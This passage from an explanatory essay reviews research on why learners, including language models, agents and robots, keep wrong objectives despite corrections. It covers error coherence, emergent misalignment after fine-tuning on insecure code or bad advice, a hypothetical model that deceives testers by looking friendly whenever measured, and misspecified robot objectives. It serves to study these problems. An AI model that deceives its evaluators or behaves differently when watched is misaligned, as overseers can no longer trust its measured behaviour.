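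A misframed objective can also produce answers that look random. The maths models that learned to choose option A are an example. If a tester keeps the options in a fixed order, a model that always chooses A has an error-incoherence of zero. If the tester shuffles them before each sample and records which number the model chose, the same model, still following the same rule, picks each of the four numbers a quarter of the time. Squared bias and variance are then both 0.75, so error-incoherence is 50 per cent, the same as for pure guessing. Similarly, a commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in some games is to play at random, so a perfect player would count as incoherent under this kind of measure.

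An agent might also have a wrong goal and lose track of it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that long runs go wrong mainly because early information stops influencing later decisions. One could test this by repeating that information just before the decision, but the post reports no such experiment.

Bias is defined only relative to a known right answer, so on open-ended safety questions Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. On the other tasks, they believe the training objective matched the intended one reasonably well. They expect bias to dominate where developers specify the objective badly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cases like CoinRun, where training left the objective ambiguous.

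RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about a model that deceives its testers. Sohl-Dickstein expects the deception to show up as bias, because the model would reliably produce an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM replies that the model would look friendly whenever anyone measured it.

### Newer measurements

Later studies found more consistency in some settings. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, and sampled 20 answers to each question from each model. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

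Graham and colleagues measured the spread of positions with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each position. The effective number of positions is e^H, so an even split between two positions counts as 2. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 effective positions, and each model took the same position in all 20 samples on between 71 and 94 per cent of questions. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from Hägele and colleagues' *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size to the one in that paper. But the questions Graham and colleagues asked excluded much of the difficulty that Hägele and colleagues were studying. Frontier models may therefore be consistent about who they are and what they value while their mistakes on hard problems still vary.

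When an agent fails a longer task, it can often pass the same task on another attempt. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A trainer who saw one failure would therefore usually be looking at a scenario the agent sometimes passed.

Some errors do repeat, though. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models could follow paths through images and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, far too often for random guessing. Errors can also go in the same direction across different questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that every model tended to predict that scientific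 advances would come later than they did, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Neither result shows a wrong objective, since a model with the right objective could make the same errors because of poor perception or a poor sense of timing.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment gives better evidence about coherence across questions. It is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

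Training a model to give bad medical advice can also make it give misaligned answers to general questions, which suggests that its behaviour is not a collection of unrelated habits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. In early experiments, they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

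Soligo and colleagues found it hard to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They added good advice on other subjects to the training data, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they reduced the share of bad advice enough to prevent the general misalignment, the model barely learned to give bad medical advice either.

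The researchers succeeded by penalising the model during training for any change in its answers outside medicine, measured by KL divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but ordinary training hadn't produced that result.

With a weaker penalty, the model also looked safe on the general questions. But when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model, the general misalignment appeared. The model had learned it, but too weakly to affect its answers.

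The researchers then took models that had learned the narrow behaviour, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples. The models became generally misaligned again, even though this training did not require bad behaviour outside medicine.

Soligo and colleagues found two reasons for this. The general solution was more efficient, fitting the medical training data better with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, because adding random noise to the learned changes harmed it less. A model trained to misbehave everywhere was better at giving bad medical advice than one trained to do only that, possibly because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and training heavily penalizes uncertainty about which are which.

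In an invented example, the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.90. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on the 95 per cent of questions it recognises as medical, and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.903. But the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the average loss is 0.11 for the general model and 0.28 for the narrow one. Language models usually recognise medical questions easily, so this may not be the whole explanation.

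"Behave badly" was easier to learn here than "behave badly, but only in medicine". This supports the first premise, because many separate errors had a common source. It also counts against the third, which assumes that an exception is easier to learn than a new framing. How easily a model learns something seems to depend on what it has already learned. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment was also more influential on the kind of text that models see in pre-training, but why models form such a broad concept is still unclear. The researchers report that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey.

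### How coherent is emergent misalignment?

Many researchers describe these models as having taken on a malicious persona, which would be a strong form of framing. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence that the misalignment has a common cause. Models fine-tuned on different bad datasets developed nearly the same misalignment direction, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or remove to make the models' answers more or less misaligned.

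Li and colleagues dispute how general that is. The misalignment directions in models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3 per cent. A trainer who applies one model's correction to another could therefore make the second model worse.

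They also found that the trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data. They measured the distance between 822 test prompts and the training prompts using the original model's internal activity, before any bad training. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best fit. Still, it suggests that bad behaviour spreads from one case to similar ones rather than appearing everywhere at once.

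Surface features also affect misalignment. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training examples but changed their format, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by about half on average. Adding a few random characters to the end of a question could also change how harmful the answer was. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that both the misalignment and its apparent repair were sensitive to details such as the length of the training answers.

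A coherent persona should also describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning the same model on six kinds of bad data and asking each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice always chose the aligned one, but when given ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65 and 97 per cent of the questions.

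The code-trained version also usually failed to identify its harmful answers as its own. When it had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97 per cent of the time if the answer was harmless and 14 per cent if it was harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar difference between datasets. Its models trained on wrong trivia answers showed strong and coherent effects, while those trained on bad code were less consistent.

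Graham and colleagues found even more incoherence in fine-tuned models. Asked 20 times who it was, a model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography, was known for claiming to be Hitler. But it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", so it seems to have learned to bring up Hitler rather than to be him. The most incoherent fine-tuned models had also become worse at school maths, so general damage may explain part of the incoherence.

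Like children's ideas about force, emergent misalignment falls somewhere between a single theory and a random collection. Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in many places, but how far the change spreads and whether the results fit together depend on the data. The evidence for coherence is strongest for the advice datasets and weakest for insecure code, the original example.

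### Models that play confused students

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested coherence in another way, by giving models a mistake and trying to correct it. Teachers and tutoring programs could practise on simulated students, but only if those students keep their misconceptions until someone addresses them. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 82 − 25 as 63. Being told to borrow from the tens column should help the pupil, but advice about a different misconception, or just being told that the answer is wrong, should not.

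Do and colleagues asked seven language models to play a student who had given a wrong answer, then gave them relevant feedback, irrelevant feedback, or told them only that the answer was wrong. They scored each model by how often it switched to the right answer after relevant feedback, minus the average rate after the other two. A student who always corrected the answer after relevant feedback, and never otherwise, would score 1. The models scored between 0 and 0.14. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself 96 per cent of the time after relevant feedback, 94 per cent after irrelevant feedback and 93 per cent after being told only that it was wrong. The smaller Llama 3.1-8B was a little more selective, at 73, 68 and 59 per cent.

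The models didn't have these misconceptions themselves, so the result doesn't show that models' misconceptions are shallow and easy to correct. The researchers gave them a wrong answer without naming the error behind it, and most could already solve the problem. Any hint of a mistake was enough for them to work out the answer properly. A model that learned the wrong task in training may have no correct solution to fall back on, or it may work out the right answer and still not use it, like the maths models that kept choosing A.

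Li and colleagues compared ordinary models told to act evil with models fine-tuned on insecure code. Both gave harmful answers, but only the fine-tuned models reliably became less harmful as questions became less similar to the training data. Instructions to play a part evidently affect behaviour differently from training, which is a further reason to distinguish the two.

The student experiment shows that a convincing explanation is poor evidence of a stable framing. When Do and colleagues asked models to explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback, several of the stronger ones gave coherent reasons that matched the intended misconception, but still dropped it after almost any feedback. The experiment also shows that a learner may change its answer after a correction without using the correction's content.

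Training could make the simulated students more stubborn. After Do and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of students who changed their minds only for relevant feedback, its score on arithmetic rose by 0.56. Much of the improvement carried over to different maths problems, so the model had learned something more general than which answers to stick to.

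## How contrary evidence is absorbed without changing the framing

A correction is also evidence that the learner's framing may be wrong. A learner who keeps the framing must explain that evidence some other way or leave it unexplained. Psychologists have listed the ways people do this, and some of them are reasonable on statistical grounds. Language models also often fail to act on corrections given partway through a task, although the reasons seem to be different.

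### Seven responses to contrary evidence

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Chinn and Brewer collected cases from classrooms, laboratories and the history of science in which someone met anomalous data, meaning observations that their theory couldn't explain. They sorted people's reactions into seven kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | A pupil read a passage that traced all food, including milk, back to green plants. She said it was about how we get milk from cows. |
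| Reject the data | Pupils who thought that a light bulb uses up electric current saw meters show the same current on both sides of it. Many said the equipment was faulty. |
| Exclude the data from the theory | Children of 6 or 7 who thought that blocks balance at the middle met some with hidden weights at one end. They declared those blocks impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. |
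| Hold the data in abeyance | A student read about quantum experiments that contradicted his view of particles. He kept the view and wrote, "I'll tell you in 20 years". |
| Reinterpret the data | A 6-year-old expected a balance with a weight in each pan to tip like a seesaw. When it stayed level, the child said that both weights were too light. |
| Change something peripheral | After three weeks of lessons on evolution, the share of students who agreed that fossils are there to confuse people rose from 1 to 7 per cent. |
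| Change the theory | In one study, more than 70 per cent of adolescents came to accept in a single session that an object's volume, not its weight, determines how much water it displaces. |

Chinn and Brewer derive their list of responses to contrary data from three decisions: whether to believe the data, whether one can explain them, and whether the theory has to change. A teacher wants only the last response on the list, which is to change the theory.

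The pupil who read about milk never took in the correction, so a teacher could try again. The child with the balance is a harder case, because that child accepted what happened and would presumably now predict, correctly, that two light weights will stay level. A teacher who tested the child with the same weights would see no sign of the mistake, although the child still thinks a balance works like a seesaw.

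Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the seven responses but added an eighth, in which people say they aren't sure whether the data are valid. This differs from abeyance, in which people accept the data and expect their theory to explain them one day. Research Outreach's *Conceptual change* (2022) summarises a later review of 86 studies in which Patrice Potvin, a science education researcher, counted eleven responses. In one of the additions, learners become less confident in their old idea without giving it up. The eleven responses occurred at comparable frequencies, so theory change was no more common than the various ways of avoiding it.

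### What decides between them

Chinn and Brewer's 1993 review lists four influences on how people respond to contrary evidence: their existing beliefs, whether a plausible alternative is available, the characteristics of the data, and how they evaluate the data.

Beliefs are hardest to change when they are entrenched, meaning that a lot of evidence supports them and the person uses them to explain many other things. People can also have personal reasons for keeping a belief. In a study by Sherman and Kunda, participants read that consuming a lot of caffeine raised the risk of a serious disease. Heavy consumers found this less persuasive than light consumers did, and rated the research methods as less sound.

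Background knowledge can help or hinder learning from contrary evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty a study that contradicted their view of whether it deters crime. Both groups became less sure of their view, but after reading a critique of the study's methods, they were more convinced of it than they had been at the start. They apparently could not think of an objection themselves, but used the critique's objections once they had read them.

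Background knowledge can also rule out an excuse. In 1912, a skull and jaw from an English gravel pit seemed to belong to an early human ancestor. Several scientists argued that the skull was human, the jaw was an ape's, and the two had ended up in the same place by chance. The find was a hoax, and the hoaxer answered them by planting similar fragments at another site. The sceptics gave in, because the same accident was too unlikely to have happened twice. They had been nearer the truth before the second find, so evidence that defeats an excuse doesn't always lead to the right theory.

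The pupils who blamed the electrical equipment knew that batteries run down and couldn't see how that would happen if all the current came back. They accepted the meter readings only after their teacher used an analogy to explain how a battery can lose energy while the current stays the same.

Ambiguous data are easy to reinterpret. Ruth Stavy heated acetone, a clear liquid that becomes a clear gas, and students resisted the conclusion that its weight hadn't changed. They were much more willing to accept this for iodine, whose coloured gas stayed visible in the tube, and many then accepted it for acetone too. This is evidence against the premise that corrections leave the framing alone, since a well-chosen example led students to accept a conclusion they had resisted when they saw the acetone directly.

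Chinn and Brewer (1993) tried to measure some of these influences in a separate experiment, reported in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*. They gave 64 undergraduates a 1,600-word text arguing that a meteor caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Some students also read about a rival theory that blamed volcanoes. All then read a finding that contradicted the meteor theory, for example that a layer of clay supposedly laid down within months or a few years had taken 10,000 years to form. Half read a weak version of the finding, based on one experiment with few details. The other half read a strong version, which the researchers had written to answer earlier participants' objections.

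Neither reading about volcanoes nor seeing stronger data made a measurable difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the meteor theory fell by 0.97 points among students who had read about volcanoes and by 0.72 among those who hadn't. Students found the strong data no more believable than the weak data. Their responses depended instead on which theory they already preferred. Only 4 of the 32 students who strongly believed the meteor theory accepted that the finding was both valid and inconsistent with it, compared with 6 of the 10 who preferred the volcano theory.

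The students chose their own sides, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and ten people is a small group. But the gap is strikingly large given that the students had learned the meteor theory from a short text and had little reason to care about it. Chinn and Brewer suggest that the rival theory had no effect because most undergraduates don't feel a need to explain the extinction of the dinosaurs. The strong data failed partly because students could still find something to criticise. Seven of the 16 who rejected the strong version criticised one of its two lines of evidence and ignored the other. Chinn and Brewer (2001) later proposed in *Models of data* that people evaluate data by trying to think of other causes for the reported events, which would explain why it is so hard to prevent every objection.

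Students who accepted the contrary finding generally lowered their belief in the meteor theory. Belief in the theory persisted mainly because most believers never accepted the finding as a problem for it.

### Evidence tests several beliefs at once

People can nearly always explain contrary evidence without changing their framing, and the reason is logical. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction follows from a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the result doesn't identify which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world, and it is now known as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

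The history of astronomy shows why people can't simply refuse to explain away evidence against a theory. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) recounts how irregularities in the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and dropped the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. Their calculations pointed to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune the next year. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it, so this time Newton's theory had been at fault.

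The philosopher Imre Lakatos described theories as having a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which people adjust to preserve the core. One of Galileo's opponents held that the moon was a perfect sphere. After seeing mountains on it through a telescope, he accepted that they existed but kept his central belief by proposing that a perfectly transparent crystal sphere enclosed them.

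Lakatos accepted such adjustments if the resulting series of theories kept producing new predictions, some of which turned out to be right. Astronomers used the proposal of an unseen planet to decide where to point their telescopes, and they found Neptune. The proposal of an invisible crystal gave them nothing new to look for. Exceptions that a learner adds after a correction often produce no new predictions either. A game-playing agent that learns "go right, but stop at this ledge" has accounted for the penalty it received, but the exception gives it no information about coins anywhere else.

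### When keeping the old belief is reasonable

Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that someone who reasons perfectly can still hold on to a belief through a lot of contrary evidence. His argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a belief after an observation. Let h be the central belief, a an auxiliary assumption, and d an observation that can't happen if both are true. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

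P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the belief before the observation, and P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the belief is true. The observation rules out only the possibility that the belief and the assumption are both true, and the formula divides the remaining probability among the other possibilities.

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of h and, if h is true, 50 per cent sure of a. After the contrary observation, they should still be 82 per cent sure of h, because the observation counts mostly against a. If they had been 90 per cent sure of a as well, their confidence in h should fall to 47 per cent. So the same observation can slightly lower one person's confidence in h and nearly halve another's, without either reasoning badly.

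The formula assumes that every remaining possibility predicts the observation perfectly. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories come close to meeting this assumption, because people consider only a few explanations and expect causes to work reliably. For example, when 4-year-olds saw a cause that only sometimes produced its effect, they inferred that something hidden was blocking the cause, not that it was unreliable.

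### Repeated and varied corrections

In a hypothetical example, a new assistant thinks summaries should be as short as possible, but the manager wants them to contain everything needed for a decision. The assistant initially considers its own framing 99 times as likely as the manager's. Then the manager sends back a summary because it leaves out the price.

If the right framing is true, a correction like this has a probability of 0.9. If the "short" framing is true, the probability is only 0.01, unless this manager happens to want prices in everything. The assistant gives that exception a prior probability of 0.2, and if it holds, the correction again has a probability of 0.9. Under the old framing, the overall probability of the correction is therefore

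0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

This is 0.209 times the 0.9 that the right framing gives, so the odds for the old framing fall from 99 to about 20.7, and the assistant still strongly favours it. The assistant has mostly learned to include prices, because the probability of the exception about prices, if the old framing is true, has risen from 20 to 96 per cent.

If the manager complains about another missing price, the same exception explains both complaints. The probability of both complaints is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.01², or about 0.162, under the old framing and 0.81 under the right one, so the odds in favour of the old framing fall only to 19.8 to 1. Further complaints about prices leave the odds there, because the old framing with its exception predicts them as well as the right framing does. Strevens's formula gives the same limit. If h is the old framing, at 99 per cent, and a is the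 assumption that prices are nothing special, at 80 per cent, then P(h | d) is 95.2 per cent, or odds of 19.8 to 1.

If the manager's second complaint is about a missing deadline and the third is about a legal risk, each needs its own exception, so each multiplies the odds by 0.209.

| Number of corrections | Odds for the old framing, same kind each time | Odds for the old framing, different kind each time |
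|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 0.9 |

After three different kinds of correction, the right framing is slightly more likely than the old one. A thousand corrections about prices alone wouldn't achieve that. Varied corrections can have this effect only if the learner gives the right framing some probability to begin with, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

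The calculation also assumes that the exceptions are independent, so it fails if one excuse can explain every correction. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that this manager objects to every omission, whatever the job requires. That would explain corrections about prices, deadlines and legal risks alike, so the odds in favour of the old framing can never fall below about 2 to 1, however varied the corrections are. Gershman describes something similar in conspiracy theories and in claims that the news media publish only "fake news", where someone who distrusts the source doesn't need a separate reason to dismiss each report.

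### Does variety work on people?

Some of the research Gershman reviews fits the example. Weber and Crocker gave people information that contradicted a stereotype of a group. The stereotype changed more when the contradictions were spread over many members than when they were concentrated in a few. People tended to put a few very atypical members into a separate category, which left their view of the rest intact. Fear in animals shows a similar pattern. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will gradually stop freezing if the tone comes without the shock, but the fear often returns later. It returns less if the rat hears the harmless tone in several places.

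Repeated contrary evidence did little by itself in an experiment by Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, reported in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*. They asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The correct rule compared each student's distance from the class average with how widely grades in that class varied, but most people find simpler rules more natural, such as ranking the higher mark first. Each participant studied five ranked pairs of students, of which either one or four contradicted the simpler rules. Those who studied the pairs freely and wrote down their thoughts learned no more from four contradictions than from one.

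But participants who had to explain why each higher-ranked student came first did learn more from four contradictions. The Bayesian account doesn't predict this. Explaining an example adds no new data, so a perfect reasoner would have drawn the same conclusion without the prompt. Some people presumably never noticed the contradictions, which is closer to ignoring data than to inventing an exception. With only one contradiction, explaining didn't help, and participants who explained learned slightly less, though the difference wasn't significant.

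Gershman argues that stubbornness by itself doesn't prove irrationality, but he doesn't claim that people really follow Bayes' rule. He notes that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and the caffeine study seems a clear case. Testing his account properly would require measuring which possibilities a person considers, how likely they find each one, and what they expect to observe under each. Nobody had done this systematically when he wrote. The worked example is therefore more useful for showing which corrections should change a framing than for predicting which ones will.

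### Feedback in the middle of a task

Developers can correct a language model without training, by telling it in the conversation that something went wrong. The model's weights stay the same, and the correction is more text for it to consider when it writes its next reply. An agent that uses software tools gets such feedback constantly. When one of its commands fails, the program running the agent, called a harness, adds the command and the error message to the transcript and prompts the model to continue.

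In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether this record makes a model less likely to issue the same command again. It made every model he tested more likely to repeat the command. He used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on simulated office tasks such as finding a contact or creating a calendar event. Three of the models also repaired short Python programs. The record multiplied the odds of each token (a word or part of a word) in the failed command by about 2.8. When the models had four possible commands to choose from in the office tasks, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

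When the models always chose their most likely next token, they never produced the failed command before seeing it fail. Afterwards, they reproduced it exactly in 19 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 43 per cent for the smallest model to none for two of the others.

A model might repeat a failed command because it doesn't understand the error message, or because it tends to copy text already in front of it. To separate these causes, Gumaan also showed the models each command followed by a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether it had worked. The change from no record of the command to the neutral acknowledgement measures copying, and the change from the neutral acknowledgement to the error message measures the effect of the message's meaning. The two add up to the total change from no record to the error message.

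The results for one model, SmolLM2-360M, show how this works. They are in natural-log units, so an increase of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole command or program by about 2.7.

| Task | Effect of copying | Effect of the message's meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office commands | +16.08 | +2.54 | +18.62 |
| Program repair | +71.02 | −0.67 | +70.35 |

On program repair, the error message made the faulty program less likely, as intended, but the copying effect was 106 times as large. The totals for the two tasks aren't comparable because programs are much longer than commands. Across the study, copying accounted for 83 per cent of the harm. The correct command also became more likely because it shared most of its text with the failed one, but its probability rose much less.

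Telling the models not to repeat a failed command didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. The deletion restored the situation that had produced the mistake, so a model that always picks its most likely answer made the same mistake again. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the harm and almost eliminated exact repeats.

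These models are tiny by current standards. Within each model family, larger models copied less, but they weren't better at using the error message. Gumaan fitted a trend in which the harm reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, then showed that leaving out one model at a time shifted this estimate to between 20 and 79 billion. The results therefore don't establish what the largest models do.

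Studies of larger models have found related problems, though without separating copying from meaning. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model attempt a problem, then try again after receiving targeted feedback from another model that had access to nearly complete correct answers. Even strong models of the time, including Claude 3.7, consistently failed to make full use of the feedback. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models their instructions a piece at a time instead of all at once, and performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six tasks. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then relied on it too much. They generally didn't recover once they had gone wrong.

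In Do and colleagues' study, the models that played confused students changed their answers far more readily, but most of them could already solve the problems. Feedback seems to work much better when a model has a good answer available.

The mistake persists in both the human responses and Gumaan's result, but for different reasons. The pupils who blamed the meters were defending an idea about electricity. Gumaan's models had no comparable idea to defend, because he had made the failed commands himself by altering correct ones, and the models had assigned them low probability beforehand. A neutral acknowledgement produced most of the harm, so the models didn't need to explain the failure away. Varied corrections might therefore not help such a model if each one quotes another mistake that it can copy. Changing how the harness records the mistake would be more useful.

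Corrections within a conversation also don't last unless developers store them or train on them. Otherwise, the model starts its next conversation with the same weights and no record of what went wrong, whereas a person who has made an exception for one case may remember it for years.

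## When feedback cannot single out the intended objective

Varied corrections can overturn a wrong framing, as they did for the assistant who wrote summaries that were too short. But this works only if the learner can represent the right framing and the corrections fit that framing better than they fit the alternatives. Otherwise, a trainer can give accurate feedback indefinitely without teaching the intended task.

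### A robot that knows nothing about the table

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can represent and choose among. Robot designers often fix this set in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries cups in a kitchen. The arm compares possible movements using a short list of features, such as speed and distance from a laptop, and learns what people want by changing the weight it gives each feature. Suppose a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. If distance from the table isn't on the list, no combination of weights means "stay near the table", so the robot can't learn this however often she pushes.

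When a person corrects a robot for a reason that isn't on its list of features, the robot may learn something else instead. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the list includes distance from the table but not distance from people. A woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

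Robots of this kind interpret a push using a model of how people choose corrections:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(u′))

Here u is the correction the person gave, and the sum runs over every correction u′ she could have given. θ is one hypothesis about what she wants, expressed as weights on the features. C_θ(u) is the cost of correction u if that hypothesis is true, including the effort of pushing, so a low cost means the correction serves her aim well. The probability of a correction is proportional to exp(−βC), and the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how closely her choices follow the costs. If β is 0, she pushes at random, and as β increases, she chooses the lowest-cost correction more reliably.

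In an invented example, the robot considers only two objectives, and the person can push its arm in three ways. Pushing the arm away from herself also lowers it slightly.

| Push | Cost if she wants the cup near the table | Cost if she wants it away from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 0 | 1 |
| Away from the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Away from herself | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the designers have fixed β at 2, and she pushes the arm away from herself. That push has a probability of 0.151 under the table hypothesis and 0.107 under the laptop hypothesis. Neither hypothesis explains the push well, but the table hypothesis makes it 1.42 times as likely. If the robot starts by assigning the two hypotheses equal probability, then after ten such pushes it assigns a 97 per cent probability to her wanting the cup near the table.

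In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a learner that uses Bayes' rule but has no true hypothesis among its options will end up putting nearly all its probability on the closest wrong one. "Closest" means having the smallest KL divergence from the process that produces the evidence, which is the same as giving that evidence the highest average log-probability. In the example, the averages are −1.89 for the table and −2.24 for the laptop, so the learner settles on the table. If two wrong hypotheses are tied for closest, the learner's belief can swing between them forever.

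More evidence therefore makes such a learner more confident without making it right. Its confidence depends on how much better the best hypothesis fits than the others, which doesn't show whether that hypothesis is any good. The best hypothesis also fits best only on the kind of evidence the learner has received, and may lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

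Bobu and colleagues solve this by having the robot infer β along with the objective. If she is pushing at random, each of the three pushes has a probability of one third, whichever objective is true. After ten pushes away from herself, random pushing is about 2,750 times as likely as purposeful pushing (β = 2) towards the table. Her pushes aren't random, but they look random to a robot with these two hypotheses, so a low β is a sign that both are wrong. The robot can then stop and ask what she meant, or ignore the push and carry on as before.

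For physical corrections, the robot has to do this while it moves, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

‖u‖² is the effort of the actual push, and ‖u*‖² is the effort of the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ sets how heavily effort counts. Someone who wanted to lower the arm would push straight down. A mostly sideways push would waste effort for that purpose, so the estimate of β is small and the robot changes its weights very little.

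In the 2020 paper, the researchers tested the idea on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. When asked to avoid the laptop, a feature on the robot's list, 10 of the 12 people gave demonstrations that left the robot with high confidence in the right objective. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all objectives, with the lowest values of β.

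Low confidence can have other causes, though. Two people strayed too close to the laptop, and when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. People also demonstrated "stay close to the table" by lowering the cup gradually, but by the robot's measure, the best movement was to drop to the table at once and stay there. Although the robot's model included this feature, the robot needed all 12 demonstrations, not just one person's, to identify it clearly.

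The 2018 paper had already included a separate study of live corrections, also with 12 people. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the researchers removed the relevant feature from the robot's list. Each participant corrected a robot that inferred β and one that always treated pushes as meaningful. The participants didn't know how either method worked.

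The researchers compared the features of the robot's final movement with those of the movement people were trying to teach. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that inferred β ended up significantly closer to the intended movement (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two robots were about equally close (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that inferred β (p = 0.0046), but they rated the two robots about the same on doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) and on understanding them (p = 0.46). Inferring β prevented harmful learning, but it didn't teach the robot what people meant, which would require giving it a new feature.

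The method may also work less well for more expressive learners such as neural networks, which can represent vastly more objectives than these robots could with about three features. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong objective that explains any given correction. The learner then needs many more corrections to tell that no single objective explains them all.

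### When a correlation breaks

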